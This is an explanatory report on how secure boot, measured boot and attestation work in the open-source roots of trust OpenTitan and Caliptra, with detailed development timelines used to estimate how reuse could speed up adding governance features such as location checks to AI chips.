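# How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took to develop, and what time their reuse could save

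## What a root of trust does and how a chip gets from design to production

A root of trust is the hardware and first code that a device must trust without checking. It checks or measures everything loaded after it. In a laptop or server, it is a small circuit with its own processor, some memory and a few secrets. It gives the device an identity that is hard to copy and lets the owner find out what software the device started. Most of these circuits are proprietary. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) repeats the usual complaint that buyers see little or none of the source code and so cannot fully judge the security. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source alternatives. Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with partners including lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England. The first OpenTitan chips went on sale inside laptops in 2026. Caliptra, which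 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block for other companies to build into their own data-center chips.

How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took to develop matters to some proposals for enforcing AI rules or treaties. These proposals would add governance features to AI chips, such as location checks, usage metering and licensing, that let an outside party check or limit what the owner does with the chips. A location check produces a claim that a certain chip is in a certain country. That claim is worth little unless the outside party can tell that it came from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware (the low-level software that runs a device's hardware). A root of trust establishes this, so governance features would depend on one, and using a ready-made one might shorten the work. The time saved depends on which parts of a chip project it replaces.

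### How a server chip starts up

When a server processor containing Caliptra powers on, the only code it can run is its boot ROM, which the factory writes into the silicon and nobody can change afterwards. The processor loads all other code from outside the chip, usually from flash memory on the circuit board, where an intruder might have altered it.

*Caliptra*, the specification maintained by the open-source consortium CHIPS Alliance, describes the boot sequence. Two boot ROMs start, the processor's own and Caliptra's. The processor's ROM waits for a signal that Caliptra is ready, then fetches Caliptra's firmware and puts it in a shared mailbox. Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signature, and the firmware runs only if the check succeeds.

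Before a chip can check firmware, the company that wrote the firmware computes a digest of it, a short number that changes if even one bit of the code does, and signs the digest with a private key. The chip can recognize the matching public key because the factory stored that key, or a digest of it, in fuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* divides the check into four steps: get the public key, recompute the code's digest, run the verification formula on the signature, and check the result. Earl Grey, the first OpenTitan chip, does this with two kinds of signature, a conventional elliptic-curve one and a newer one (SLH-DSA) meant to withstand quantum computers.

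Each piece of code that passes its check takes over and checks the next piece. On Earl Grey, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the boot ROM checks the second stage's signature against the keys of the company that set up the chip at the factory, and the second stage checks the owner's code against the owner's keys. If the second stage's signature is bad, the ROM tries a spare copy of that stage, and if that fails too, the chip does not start. This process is called secure boot because the device does not run code that lacks an authorized signature.

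In measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next one and stores it somewhere safe before handing over control. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* defines this process as only recording the digest for someone to examine later, without verifying the next piece of code. In the server example, the processor stores these measurements in Caliptra. Caliptra has room for eight before its own firmware is running, and a processor that needs more has to go without attestation until the next full restart.

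People confuse secure boot and measured boot because many systems use both, but only measured boot gives an outside inspector evidence of what the machine started. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), which covers ordinary PCs, warns administrators not to confuse the two, because secure boot enforces a policy locally and has no mechanism of its own for proving its state to an external party. Measured boot records malicious code as faithfully as good code, but it doesn't stop that code from running. Google combines evidence with enforcement on its own servers. Google's *Boot integrity* explains that each server needs a credential to talk to other servers, and its security chip decrypts that credential only if the measurements match an approved list. A server that started the wrong operating system may still be running, but it can't join the cluster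 or receive jobs until it is repaired.

A list of digests proves nothing unless a trustworthy key has signed it, and this is where the device secret comes in. Every Caliptra chip carries a random number of its own, scrambled, in its fuses. At a cold start the hardware unscrambles the number, uses it to derive further secrets and clears it at once, so that software never reads it. The derivation folds the measurements in. Write s₀ for a secret that descends from the device secret. Then

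s₁ = mix(s₀, digest of the first firmware stage, security state)

s₂ = mix(s₁, digest of the main firmware)

where "mix" is a one-way function and the security state records, among other things, whether debugging access is open. The chip derives one pair of signing keys from s₁ and another from s₂. Altered firmware has a different digest, so it ends up with different keys, and it cannot sign as if it were the approved version. The industry standard for this scheme is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, and OpenTitan uses it as well.

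A chain of certificates also links the keys. During manufacture, the vendor signs a certificate for the chip's permanent identity key. The chip uses that key to sign a certificate for a second key, which the owner can renew. It uses the second key to sign a certificate for the s₁ key that includes the measurement of the first firmware stage. It then uses the s₁ key to sign a certificate for the s₂ key that includes the measurement of the next stage. A remote party who knows only the vendor's public key can therefore follow the certificates down to the firmware that is running now.

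Attestation is the signed report this process produces. The IETF, which standardizes internet protocols, names the participants in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester, here the server chip, produces evidence. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a policy, such as a list of acceptable firmware versions. A relying party, which under a treaty might be an inspectorate, then decides what to do with the result.

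A valid report identifies the firmware but doesn't show whether it has bugs. Caliptra's first generation had only a passive mode, in which it signs whatever measurements the host processor supplies, including false ones. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the host as a threat but leaves the countermeasure field for that entry blank. The second generation adds a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra authenticates the list of the processor's firmware and authorizes each item on it, so it relies less on the host to supply accurate measurements.

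### A separate chip or a block inside one

OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a discrete root of trust, a separate security chip that sits on the circuit board next to the main processor. Caliptra is an integrated root of trust, a reusable piece of design (an IP block) that goes inside someone else's chip and has no package or pins of its own. OpenTitan also has an integrated version, Darjeeling, which OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a hardware security block for larger chips.

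A discrete security chip connects to the flash memory and the processor through wiring on the board. Someone with physical access can attach a small device to that wiring and feed the processor different code from the code the security chip examined. CHIPS Alliance says that physical attackers of reasonable skill can defeat a discrete chip's detection this way, and that a root of trust inside the processor is much harder to get around. This is a serious advantage of integration for AI chips whose owner might want to cheat. Google uses both kinds in its server design, with Caliptra inside the chip package and a discrete Titan chip, for which it draws on OpenTitan, between the boot flash and the main processors.

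Discrete chips, however, have a scheduling advantage. Their makers can manufacture a chip, find its faults and manufacture it again on their own calendar. An integrated block is manufactured as part of its host processor, so a serious hardware fault in the block can require a new version of the whole processor.

### The stages of a chip project

A project starts with a specification, a written description of what the chip must do. A technical committee at OpenTitan reviews the specification and votes on it. Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level code), the source code from which software tools generate the digital circuit. OpenTitan grades each block by its maturity. A block first works in part, then has all its features, then has all its countermeasures against attack, and finally needs only bug fixes.

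Design verification runs alongside the design work. Engineers simulate the circuit, or prove properties of it mathematically, before any factory is involved. This is often the larger part of the job. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* puts verification at up to 70% of total project effort, depending on the design. OpenTitan runs more than 40,000 tests a night, which exercise over 90% of the code and over 90% of the listed functions. Fixing a fault found at this stage requires an edit and another round of tests. If the fault is in a block the committee has already signed off, the block goes back to development until the fault is fixed.

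Once the team declares an RTL freeze, it changes the code only to fix serious faults. By then, according to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023), the design is good enough that "a tapeout is expected to succeed". In physical design, which comes next, engineers turn the logic into a layout of transistors and wires for a particular factory process. They also have to add parts that no open-source release contains. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* names analog circuits such as the source of random numbers, the factory's own memory and power designs, and vendor-specific software. Changes already take more work at this stage. If a signal arrives too late in the layout, engineers may have to change the logic, and the verification team must then test it again.

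At tape-out, the finished layout goes to the factory, which uses it to make a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit. One set costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, according to SemiAnalysis. The first wafers yield a small batch of engineering samples for the laboratory. Engineers power them up, check them against the specification and measure them across a range of voltages and temperatures. They also adjust the factory tests and work to increase the share of usable chips. According to the trade site AnySilicon, many schedules treat the first chips as a finished product, which is "almost never true".

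The samples often show that the chip needs a respin, a corrected version that has to be manufactured again with new masks. SemiAnalysis writes that the first version of a large chip rarely goes into production and that each respin adds months. Its *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) gives the example of Intel's Ice Lake server processor. Intel was testing the first chips in late 2018, needed many further versions, and launched the product in April 2021. Ice Lake is an extreme case and a far bigger chip than a root of trust, but OpenTitan also went to tape-out twice. The release notes for its production version, *Earlgrey PROD M2*, list several pages of changes since the engineering samples, including new features, space savings and fixes. One fix was for alerts that had not all been reaching the circuit that handles them.

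Before a chip can serve as a root of trust, it must also be given its secrets, a step called provisioning. Under OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a new chip starts in a locked state, moves to a test state with debugging enabled, and then to a production state with debugging disabled. Each move burns fuses, so it cannot be undone. The factory may install the root secrets only after the chip has left the test state. The secrets can come from the chip's own random number generator or from a secure appliance, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes the appliance as much faster. The manufacturer then certifies the identity key. Chips with Caliptra need similar provisioning. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* requires both fuse values and an identity certificate before a device is fully operational. All of this has to work at factory speed before volume production can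 begin. The product launch comes later, when a company sells machines containing the chips.

Fixing a fault costs little until the RTL freeze, more during physical design, and far more after tape-out. The vendor can release a new signed version of the firmware at any time, but the boot ROM and the RTL are fixed in silicon after tape-out. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated bug-hunting in these designs, notes that such flaws persist in every deployed device. A respin helps only the chips made after it. Designers can reduce this problem a little by planning for it. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* specifies a way to patch the ROM of integrated versions in the field, but advises against relying on it except for very rare, critical bugs. Designers usually keep the boot ROM as small as possible and verify it exhaustively, which is one reason a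 root of trust takes so long to develop for its size.

### Three meanings of "finished"

Because the stages stretch over years, a statement that a root of trust was finished on a certain date can mean that the design was released, that working samples existed, or that a product was on sale. A released design has frozen RTL that others can build from. OpenTitan's published timeline puts these stages for Earl Grey at June 2023, February 2024 and March 2026, a range of almost three years. Announcements don't always make clear which stage is meant. The timeline lists "commercial availability" in February 2024, and Google later explained that this was based on engineering samples. Two years later, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that the chip was in laptops anyone could buy.

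With Caliptra, the consortium can finish only in the first sense. Samples and products are made by the integrators, the companies that build the block into their own chips, and they may disclose little about when they completed each stage. CHIPS Alliance wants integrators to use the code unmodified, and leaves the physical countermeasures, analog parts, post-manufacturing testing and certification to them. An AI-chip company that adopted either design would also start from released RTL. It could skip most of the specification, coding and block-level verification that the two projects have already done, but would still have to take its own chip through every stage from physical design onward.

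## OpenTitan from announcement to shipping product, 2018 to 2026

Google announced OpenTitan on November 5, 2019, as a root of trust for data-center servers, storage devices and peripherals. On March 4, 2026, 76 months later, Google reported that the first chip was shipping in Chromebooks. Work on OpenTitan began before the announcement. OpenTitan's published timeline and Google both give 2018 as the start, while lowRISC's *A major milestone for OpenTitan* (2023) gives 2019. Before the launch the partners worked under embargo in a private repository, according to an early OpenTitan page, and by launch day they had made 2,500 commits (saved changes to the code). If work began in 2018, it took between 7 years 2 months and 8 years 2 months to reach the first sale.

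| Milestone | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 2018 | – |
| Public announcement | November 5, 2019 | 0 |
| Feature freeze | April 2023 | 41 |
| RTL freeze for the first chip | June 15, 2023 | 43 |
| First Earl Grey tape-out | mid-2023 (official timeline: November 2023) | about 43 (48) |
| Validated engineering samples | February 13, 2024 | 51 |
| Feature set of the production version settled | April 8, 2024 | 53 |
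| Nuvoton announces the Chromebook plan | May 30, 2024 | 54 |
| Production fabrication announced | February 6, 2025 | 63 |
| Chromebooks on sale | March 4, 2026 | 76 |

The official timeline matches the announcements made at the time except on the first tape-out. An entry for November 2023 is titled "Earl Grey tapeout" but describes the integrated design, a different product. When lowRISC released that design on November 13, it wrote in *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023) that Earl Grey, the discrete chip, had taped out six months earlier. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) gives June 2023, and zeroRISC (2024), a start-up in the project, gives mid-2023. The November label looks like a mistake, so the tape-out belongs at about month 43, not month 48.

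Even June may be too early if tape-out means sending a finished layout to the factory. On June 15, Google had only just released the design for layout and fabrication, and two weeks later the project published another release candidate. The partners seem to have used "tape-out" loosely to mean handing the code to the physical designers. They don't appear to have published the date the layout went to the factory.

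The dates for the samples are also imprecise. Google expected them by the end of 2023. In *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, published in August 2024, zeroRISC wrote that the first ones had come back "earlier this year", and lowRISC announced validated chips on February 13 of that year. If both are right, the laboratory had at most six weeks with them. Under OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, validation ends only after engineers have run the whole test plan on the chip and documented the faults, and lowRISC did not claim in its announcement to have reached that stage. Buyers could get the chips only through an early-access program.

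### Who built it

Google started the project and became its first customer. It had been shipping devices with roots of trust bought from other companies since 2009, had decided by 2014 that it needed its own, and had built a proprietary chip called Titan before it began OpenTitan. Computerworld's report on the launch listed four partners besides lowRISC: the university ETH Zurich, the security company Giesecke+Devrient (through its mobile security arm), the Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton and the storage company Western Digital. Seagate, Winbond, Rivos and zeroRISC joined later.

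Nuvoton, which makes the chip, said when it announced the Chromebook plan that it had already supplied Google with controllers for Chromebooks and servers for a decade (Nuvoton, 2024). Its affiliate Winbond, which makes flash memory, worked on an integrated version that can use secure flash outside the chip. Rivos wanted a root of trust to build into its own chiplets, and Seagate wanted one for storage devices. Giesecke+Devrient contributed experience with operating systems for secure chips. Dominic Rizzo, who led OpenTitan at Google when it launched, founded zeroRISC in April 2023, two months before the RTL freeze, and stayed on the project. Google now considers it an advantage of working in the open that people can change employers without the project losing what they know.

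lowRISC hosts all this. Gavin Ferris, Alex Bradbury and Robert Mullins founded it in 2014 at the University of Cambridge, and it is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose. It employs engineers of its own, maintains the code and gives companies that might compete with each other neutral ground to work on. Large changes need a written proposal and a vote of the technical committee, whose members come from different organizations. lowRISC does not sell the chips. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, lowRISC classes itself as a steward of open-source designs, while a company that puts the designs into a product for sale is the manufacturer and carries most of the legal burden. That company must also report any vulnerabilities it finds back to lowRISC and share its fixes.

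The partners had made over 20,000 commits by June 2023, over 24,200 by February 2025 and over 29,200 by March 2026. The average was about 400 a month before the RTL freeze, 210 a month from then until production began, and 385 a month after that. Commits are a crude measure of effort, and these counts cover the integrated design as well as Earl Grey. But the drop fits with much of the work having moved to layout and manufacturing, and the later rise coincides with the start of a second generation. At the RTL freeze, Google counted 140 contributors and lowRISC counted more than 165. Google's count had risen to over 275 by March 2026.

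### The 43 months before the RTL freeze

Neither Google nor lowRISC seems to have published a breakdown of how the engineers spent this time, but what they had built by the end gives a rough idea. Earl Grey had about 35 blocks, all using a standard interface, including a processor with a second copy that checks its output, several cryptographic accelerators and the ordinary circuits for communicating with other chips. Only a third of the repository's 1.5 million lines of code described hardware. The rest included test suites, firmware, and tools for signing code and controlling the chip.

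Much of this did not exist in open form when the project started. The University of Cambridge notes that open collaboration on hardware required a new methodology, which lowRISC calls the Silicon Commons. In practice this meant common coding rules, graded stages of maturity, public test results and a procedure for making decisions across companies. The partners also needed their own test boards. Before a chip exists, engineers can load its design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure, and run real firmware on it far faster than in a simulation. lowRISC's subsidiary NewAE made a board for this and released it in small numbers in 2021, when parts were scarce. lowRISC's *How we run CI for our open source silicon projects* mentions that the project needs more than a dozen such boards to avoid queues.

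Writing a feature could take much less time than getting it ready for silicon. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan* (Jade Philipoom, zeroRISC, 2024) describes how one feature went from idea to frozen code: support for SPHINCS+, the quantum-resistant signature scheme in Earl Grey, now called SLH-DSA. Peter Schwabe, one of the scheme's inventors, suggested at a conference in 2022 that the chip could run it without hardware changes. The next day, a prototype checked its first signature in simulation. A few weeks of tuning made the prototype three times faster.

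By late November 2022 the team wanted the feature in the first chip, and the tape-out schedule required the final ROM code by June 2023. Philipoom presented a proposal in December to the technical committee, which asked for more detail and approved a revised version at its next meeting, so production coding began in early January. The signature check was complete at the end of February, after about a dozen reviewed changes, but the boot sequence did not use it yet. The team spent the next few months connecting it to the boot sequence, changing how the ROM stores keys, extending the signing tool and testing everything together.

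Some of the effort went into defending against physical attacks, which ordinary software developers can ignore. An attacker holding the chip can disturb its power supply or fire a laser at it to try to flip the one bit that means "signature valid". The engineers therefore made the check build up, step by step, a 32-bit number that unlocks the next boot stage, so there is no single yes-or-no result to flip. They also kept the conventional signature check in place when SLH-DSA is turned on, in case the new code had a bug. The prototype had taken a day, but making it fit for a boot ROM took about seven months.

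OpenTitan froze its RTL in June 2023 to meet a deadline, with some work unfinished. The project normally requires every block to reach the last design stage by RTL freeze, but according to its release notes of June 29, only 14 of the 35 had. The other 21 were at an intermediate stage that the team defined for this release alone. The USB and debugging blocks had waivers because their tests did not meet the requirements. The engineers left out one requested feature for lack of time, and they left some known faults for software to work around. For example, the circuit that measures voltages could get stuck in a mode that used much more power. A check on signals that pass between parts of the chip with different clocks had found no errors a few days earlier, but it reported 67 after last-minute fixes.

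None of this would be acceptable in a finished product, but the partners did not intend this version as one. The release notes call it an engineering sample throughout and list two blocks that did not have to work. The design frozen at month 43 was therefore good enough to manufacture and learn from.

### A second version before production

Production fabrication began about 12 months after the samples were validated, and Google reported that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale 13 months after that, for a total of 25 months.

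The first 12 months are better documented. OpenTitan's release notes of April 8, 2024 list the changes engineers had made so far in revising the chip. They moved the keys for checking firmware from the boot ROM to fuses, so that a manufacturer could choose keys without changing the masks. They added longer versions of a standard hash function. They replaced the random number generators that disguise the chip's power use during encryption, because an attacker might have guessed the old generators' state by brute force. They widened the switch that turns on the second, checking processor from one bit to four, which makes the processor harder to disable with a single disturbance. They also fixed the voltage-measuring circuit, which was on the previous summer's list of known faults.

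The evidence suggests that this was a planned second version rather than a respin forced by faults in the samples. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, numbers reports and changes in order. The notes of June 29, 2023 cite number 19058, and the replacement of the random number generators is number 19091. An engineer therefore probably opened number 19091 within weeks of the first freeze, months before any samples existed. When lowRISC announced the samples, it also promised an updated Earl Grey. Testing the samples may well have added items to the list, but the partners have not said which.

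After April 2024 the team turned to hardening and verification, but requirements kept changing. The US standards institute NIST had made a small change to SPHINCS+ while standardizing it, which altered every signature. Philipoom describes making the matching change in May 2024, before NIST had released official test data. The same month, just before a code freeze, a partner's infrastructure turned out to need a different hash function inside the scheme. The committee approved the switch and the engineers made it in time. Both changes affected the boot ROM, so they had to be right before tape-out.

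The partners have not published a date for the production tape-out. Google had production chips ready for laboratory testing by February 6, 2025, so the layout probably went to the factory in the second half of 2024. Those chips were ready about eight months after the May 2024 code freeze, and the first version took a similar seven or eight months from RTL freeze to samples. Layout and fabrication together thus seem to have taken more than half a year each time, regardless of how much of the design the engineers reused.

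### From production chips to Chromebooks and data centers

The last 13 months are harder to account for, but finishing the factory software probably took up some of them. Ecosyste.ms' *lowRISC/opentitan issues and pull requests* shows that in autumn 2024 developers were still changing the firmware that installs secrets during manufacture, the rules for chip ownership and the layout of the flash memory. When Google announced production in February 2025, it listed the reference provisioning firmware as "coming soon", so chips existed before the software for giving them their identities was published.

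The chip also had to pass outside tests. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton to attack both the samples and the production chips. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, published in June 2026 when the institute formally joined the project, says that the aim was to assess the chip before deployment and that the work led to several hardening measures. Certification probably did not delay the sale. In September 2026, six months after the laptops went on sale, Antmicro's *Nuvoton NPCR1 OpenTitan based secure MCU in Renode*, which gives the chip's commercial name, still described its US government and Common Criteria certifications as targets.

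The remaining time may have depended more on the laptops than on the chip. In May 2024 Nuvoton promised volume production by 2025. In February 2025 Google expected larger volumes that spring and Chromebooks with the chip later that year. Google reported the laptops in March 2026, at least two months late unless some models had reached shops before the announcement. It didn't explain the timing. If the spring volumes arrived on time, Nuvoton could supply chips for most of a year before Google announced a product. The laptops' own development schedules could explain this gap, because a root of trust goes into a new laptop model when that model is designed. An undisclosed production or firmware problem could also explain it.

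Deployment in data centers, the first use Google named in 2019, has taken longer. In February 2025 Google expected it to follow shortly after the Chromebooks. In March 2026 Google wrote that engineers were bringing the chip up in its servers and that deployment should come later in the year. As of early December 2026 there seems to be no announcement of that deployment. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), from July, mentions only Chromebooks as shipping with the chip.

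Other accounts are less clear about whether the chip is already in Google's data centers. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes it as "soon in Google data centers" near the beginning but as integrated into servers near the end. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* lists OpenTitan among the open-source projects that Google contributes to and uses in its security hardware and software, which could equally mean that Google reuses OpenTitan designs or that it runs Earl Grey chips. Google may have begun the deployment without announcing it, but so far there is only a planned date, with no public confirmation that it has started.

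### The second generation, and what one case can show

OpenTitan is a single, unusual case, because the partners designed the chip while also writing the tests, building the boards and working out how ten organizations could agree on a change. A later project inherits most of that work, so the 43 months before the RTL freeze and the 76 months to a product are poor estimates of the time a second project needs. But Google and Nuvoton both knew the field well, and a less experienced team might have taken longer on the same chip.

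The 33 months after the RTL freeze included less one-time work, because any new chip has to go through the stages from layout to product launch. But they also included a second tape-out, which the partners had planned from early on, and a wait for laptops, so 33 months is not the minimum either.

Earl Grey 2, the second generation, will be a better guide to the time reuse could save because it starts from the finished first chip. Its main purpose is to support ML-DSA, which makes signatures, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key. Both are quantum-resistant schemes based on lattice mathematics. According to lowRISC, the first chip has neither because they became standards only in August 2024, three months after the code freeze for the production version. SLH-DSA could be added to the first chip as software because the hash hardware it needs was already there. The lattice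 schemes required new hardware because they need larger memories, faster accelerators and further work to protect them against physical attacks.

The partners are also changing many other parts of the design. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, the new chip replaces the flash memory and fuses with resistive memory, which suits newer manufacturing processes, and adds CHERI, a hardware scheme that stops software from accessing memory it isn't authorized to use. As of November 2026, the datasheet described the design as still in development. Some of the hardest parts already exist. lowRISC presented one of them, a version of ML-DSA hardened against attacks that measure the chip's power use, in *A side-channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan*.

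Most of the new features on OpenTitan's roadmap are due to be in development from early or mid-2026, functionally complete by the end of the year and mature in 2027, though the roadmap describes these dates as "proposals, not commitments". lowRISC expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027. If the plan holds, the second generation will have a complete set of features about a year after most of the work began, compared with more than four years for the first. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved by reuse, because some of the pieces are older than the roadmap. For example, a CHERI version of the processor has been available since 2023.

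The partners have given no date for Earl Grey 2's tape-out or for a product that uses it. The production version of the first chip reached the "functionality complete" milestone in April 2024 and was in Chromebooks 23 months later. At the same pace, Earl Grey 2 would go on sale in autumn 2028. That is probably optimistic, because the first chip had already been fabricated once when its 23 months began, while Earl Grey 2 will be fabricated for the first time, on a new process and with a new kind of memory.

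## Caliptra from specification to data-center chips, 2022 to 2026

Caliptra was ready for others to build from much sooner after its announcement than OpenTitan was. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra on October 18, 2022, and the project released version 1.0 of the code 16 months later. OpenTitan took 43 months from its announcement to its first RTL freeze. AMD's EPYC 9006 server processors launched on July 23, 2026, 45 months after Caliptra's announcement. They seem to be the first large data-center chips whose maker confirms that they contain Caliptra. Almost two-thirds of those 45 months came after the release of version 1.0.

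### Why four competitors built one block

A cloud server holds many chips that run their own firmware, including processors, AI accelerators, network cards, drives and the management controller, a small computer that lets the operator control the machine remotely. In 2022 the root of trust in these chips varied by maker, and some chips had none. An operator that wanted evidence from every chip had to deal with each maker's design separately. In its 2023 slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the Caliptra project called this variety a "massive drain" on cloud companies' operations and on their customers' experience. According to the Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-center operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, the industry had tried to compensate for the differences with separate security chips on the motherboard.

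Confidential computing, which isolates and encrypts customers' data while a server processes it, made the problem more pressing. Customers who use it can see the measurements of the devices that handle their data, and OCP noted that each chip now had to prove that it could be trusted.

SemiAnalysis reported how the rivals came together, based on conversations with engineers at the OCP summit where the companies announced Caliptra. Google and Microsoft each wanted a root of trust inside their own chips and their suppliers' chips, but had different designs in mind. AMD heard both requests and tried to get its partners to agree on one design. Nvidia joined later. SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require Caliptra in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip they bought. In 2024, Google publicly described a milder approach, saying it was working with suppliers to make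 sure their chips included Caliptra.

The companies could share the design because none of them planned to compete on it. When Caliptra was announced, a security director at AMD said that it was about consistency and that chipmakers should not use it for features of their own. Microsoft's Bryan Kelly warned that security hardware gets weaker as managers keep adding good ideas to it. The founders therefore prohibited proprietary versions of the firmware. This rule also limits what a regulator could do with Caliptra. A chipmaker required to add usage metering, for example, would have to put it outside the block or persuade the founders to accept it.

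### Who controls the design

OCP publishes the major versions of the specification. CHIPS Alliance has hosted the RTL, tests and firmware since December 2022, when it announced that the project had joined (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone can use the block in a chip for free, attend the project's meetings, or contribute code after signing a license agreement.

A technical committee makes the main decisions, and only the four founders have seats on it. CHIPS Alliance explained in a 2025 presentation that major technical issues need a three-quarters vote, and that the committee also decides on governance and on licensing the Caliptra trademark. If each founder has one vote, three of them can overrule the fourth. Shah (2024) noted in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that Intel, the other big maker of server processors, was not among the companies developing Caliptra in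 2024 and was promoting its own on-chip security technology.

### Four years of releases

| Date | Milestone | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2022 | Announcement, with version 0.5 of the specification | 0 |
| December 13, 2022 | Project joins CHIPS Alliance | 2 |
| August 2023 | Planned release of RTL and boot ROM | 10 |
| February 2024 | Version 1.0 (in the press in April) | 16 |
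| September 2024 | Version 1.1 | 23 |
| April 2025 | Version 2.0 | 30 |
| October 2025 | Version 2.1 | 36 |
| July 23, 2026 | AMD launches the EPYC 9006 series | 45 |
| October 2026 | Version 2.2 on the program of the OCP summit | 48 |

The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from the roadmap in the 2025 presentation. Other documents give later dates, partly because the specification came out after the code. CHIPS Alliance (2024) dates version 1.0 of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. Only a preview of version 2.0 appeared in October 2024, though some accounts date the version itself to that month. A CHIPS Alliance post from October 2024, listed in API Evangelist's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024), still described 2.0 as planned.

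Version 1.0 seems to have arrived about six months late. The founders said at Hot Chips that the RTL and boot ROM would come out in August 2023, with the rest of the firmware right after. But the version that the security firm NCC Group audited for Microsoft that August and September was still 0.9 (*Public Report*, 2023). The founders' slides give no version number, so they may have meant 0.9, in which case they were not late. The next delay was small. The roadmap scheduled version 2.1 for September 2025, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL on October 15.

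Even with a delay, 16 months is short compared with OpenTitan's 43, partly because the founders had done a lot of work before the announcement. They don't seem to have said when they started. Version 0.5 already covered the architecture, the implementation and how to build the block into a chip. They also had some code. AMD's chief technology officer described the RTL as available that day, while Russinovich, his counterpart at Microsoft's cloud business, wrote that it would follow.

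The founders also had less to build. They used VeeR, an open-source core that CHIPS Alliance already hosted, as Caliptra's processor. Caliptra needs no peripherals of its own, and the first version left recovery from damaged firmware to the host chip. Because the project delivers only code, its 16 months are comparable only with OpenTitan's time to RTL freeze, and Caliptra was still a smaller job than OpenTitan up to that point.

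Version 1.0 gave a chip its identity, stored its measurements and signed its attestation reports. Its firmware could also check signatures made with LMS, a quantum-resistant scheme based on hash functions. Version 1.1 fixed bugs, added hardware to speed up LMS and elliptic-curve signatures, and let Caliptra distinguish callers by privilege level.

Version 1.2 has new firmware and a new boot ROM but no new RTL. It mainly adds a signed list that Caliptra can check the host's firmware against. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* shows that the 1.2 firmware also runs on 1.0 and 1.1 hardware. A company whose chip already contained the 1.0 block could therefore get most of the new functions through an update, except those that depend on the newer ROM. The speed improvements in version 1.1, however, required new RTL and so a new chip.

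Version 2.0 was a much bigger step, adding ML-DSA signatures and turning the block into a full subsystem. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM and L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft and Google developed L.O.C.K. with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Version 2.2 adds a USB connection for loading firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled a talk on version 2.2 for October 15, 2026, along with one about new tests written by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft. CHIPS Alliance's list of releases still ends at version 2.1.

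CHIPS Alliance also warns integrators to use only RTL 2.0.2 or later in the 2.0 line, because of what the boot ROM requires. A company that had started its design with an earlier 2.0 release would need to replace the RTL before tape-out. The 2.0 hardware was therefore probably not yet safe to manufacture in April 2025.

### From a passive block to a subsystem

In the 1.x versions, Caliptra depends on the host chip for its firmware and measurements. It can respond to requests but cannot start a transfer on the host chip's internal connections, according to the Hot Chips slides. The fuses and flash memory are outside the Caliptra block.

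A passive block is easy to add to an existing chip because the maker can leave the rest of the boot process unchanged. But the chip still needs other hardware to control booting, manage the fuses, track whether it is in a test or production state, and recover when its firmware is damaged. A large processor maker has already built these parts for earlier chips, while a start-up designing its first AI chip would have to develop or buy them.

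Version 2.0 supplies most of them. Its subsystem includes controllers for the fuses and the life cycle, some of which come from OpenTitan, and a second processor called the manufacturer control unit (MCU). The MCU runs the firmware that is specific to the host chip. Startup in this mode goes roughly as follows:

1. The MCU's boot ROM opens a recovery interface, through which another chip on the board can send firmware over a two-wire connection called I3C.
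2. Caliptra takes in its own firmware and checks it.
3. Caliptra loads the MCU's firmware.
4. The MCU receives the firmware for the rest of the host chip.

The founders planned for both arrangements from the beginning. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that the host's boot ROM would still control startup in older server designs, while Caliptra would control startup and resets in newer ones. Version 2.0 came 14 months after version 1.0. CHIPS Alliance still offers the passive mode in 2.0 and 2.1, so an integrator can use the new cryptography without giving Caliptra control of startup.

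The subsystem also provides a place for some governance features. The founders control Caliptra's own ROM and firmware, but the MCU is meant to run chipmakers' code. A company could probably put a location check or a usage meter on the MCU and use Caliptra to prove which version was running, without asking the founders to change anything. The company would still have to design any features that need new circuits itself, such as counters inside the accelerator's arithmetic units.

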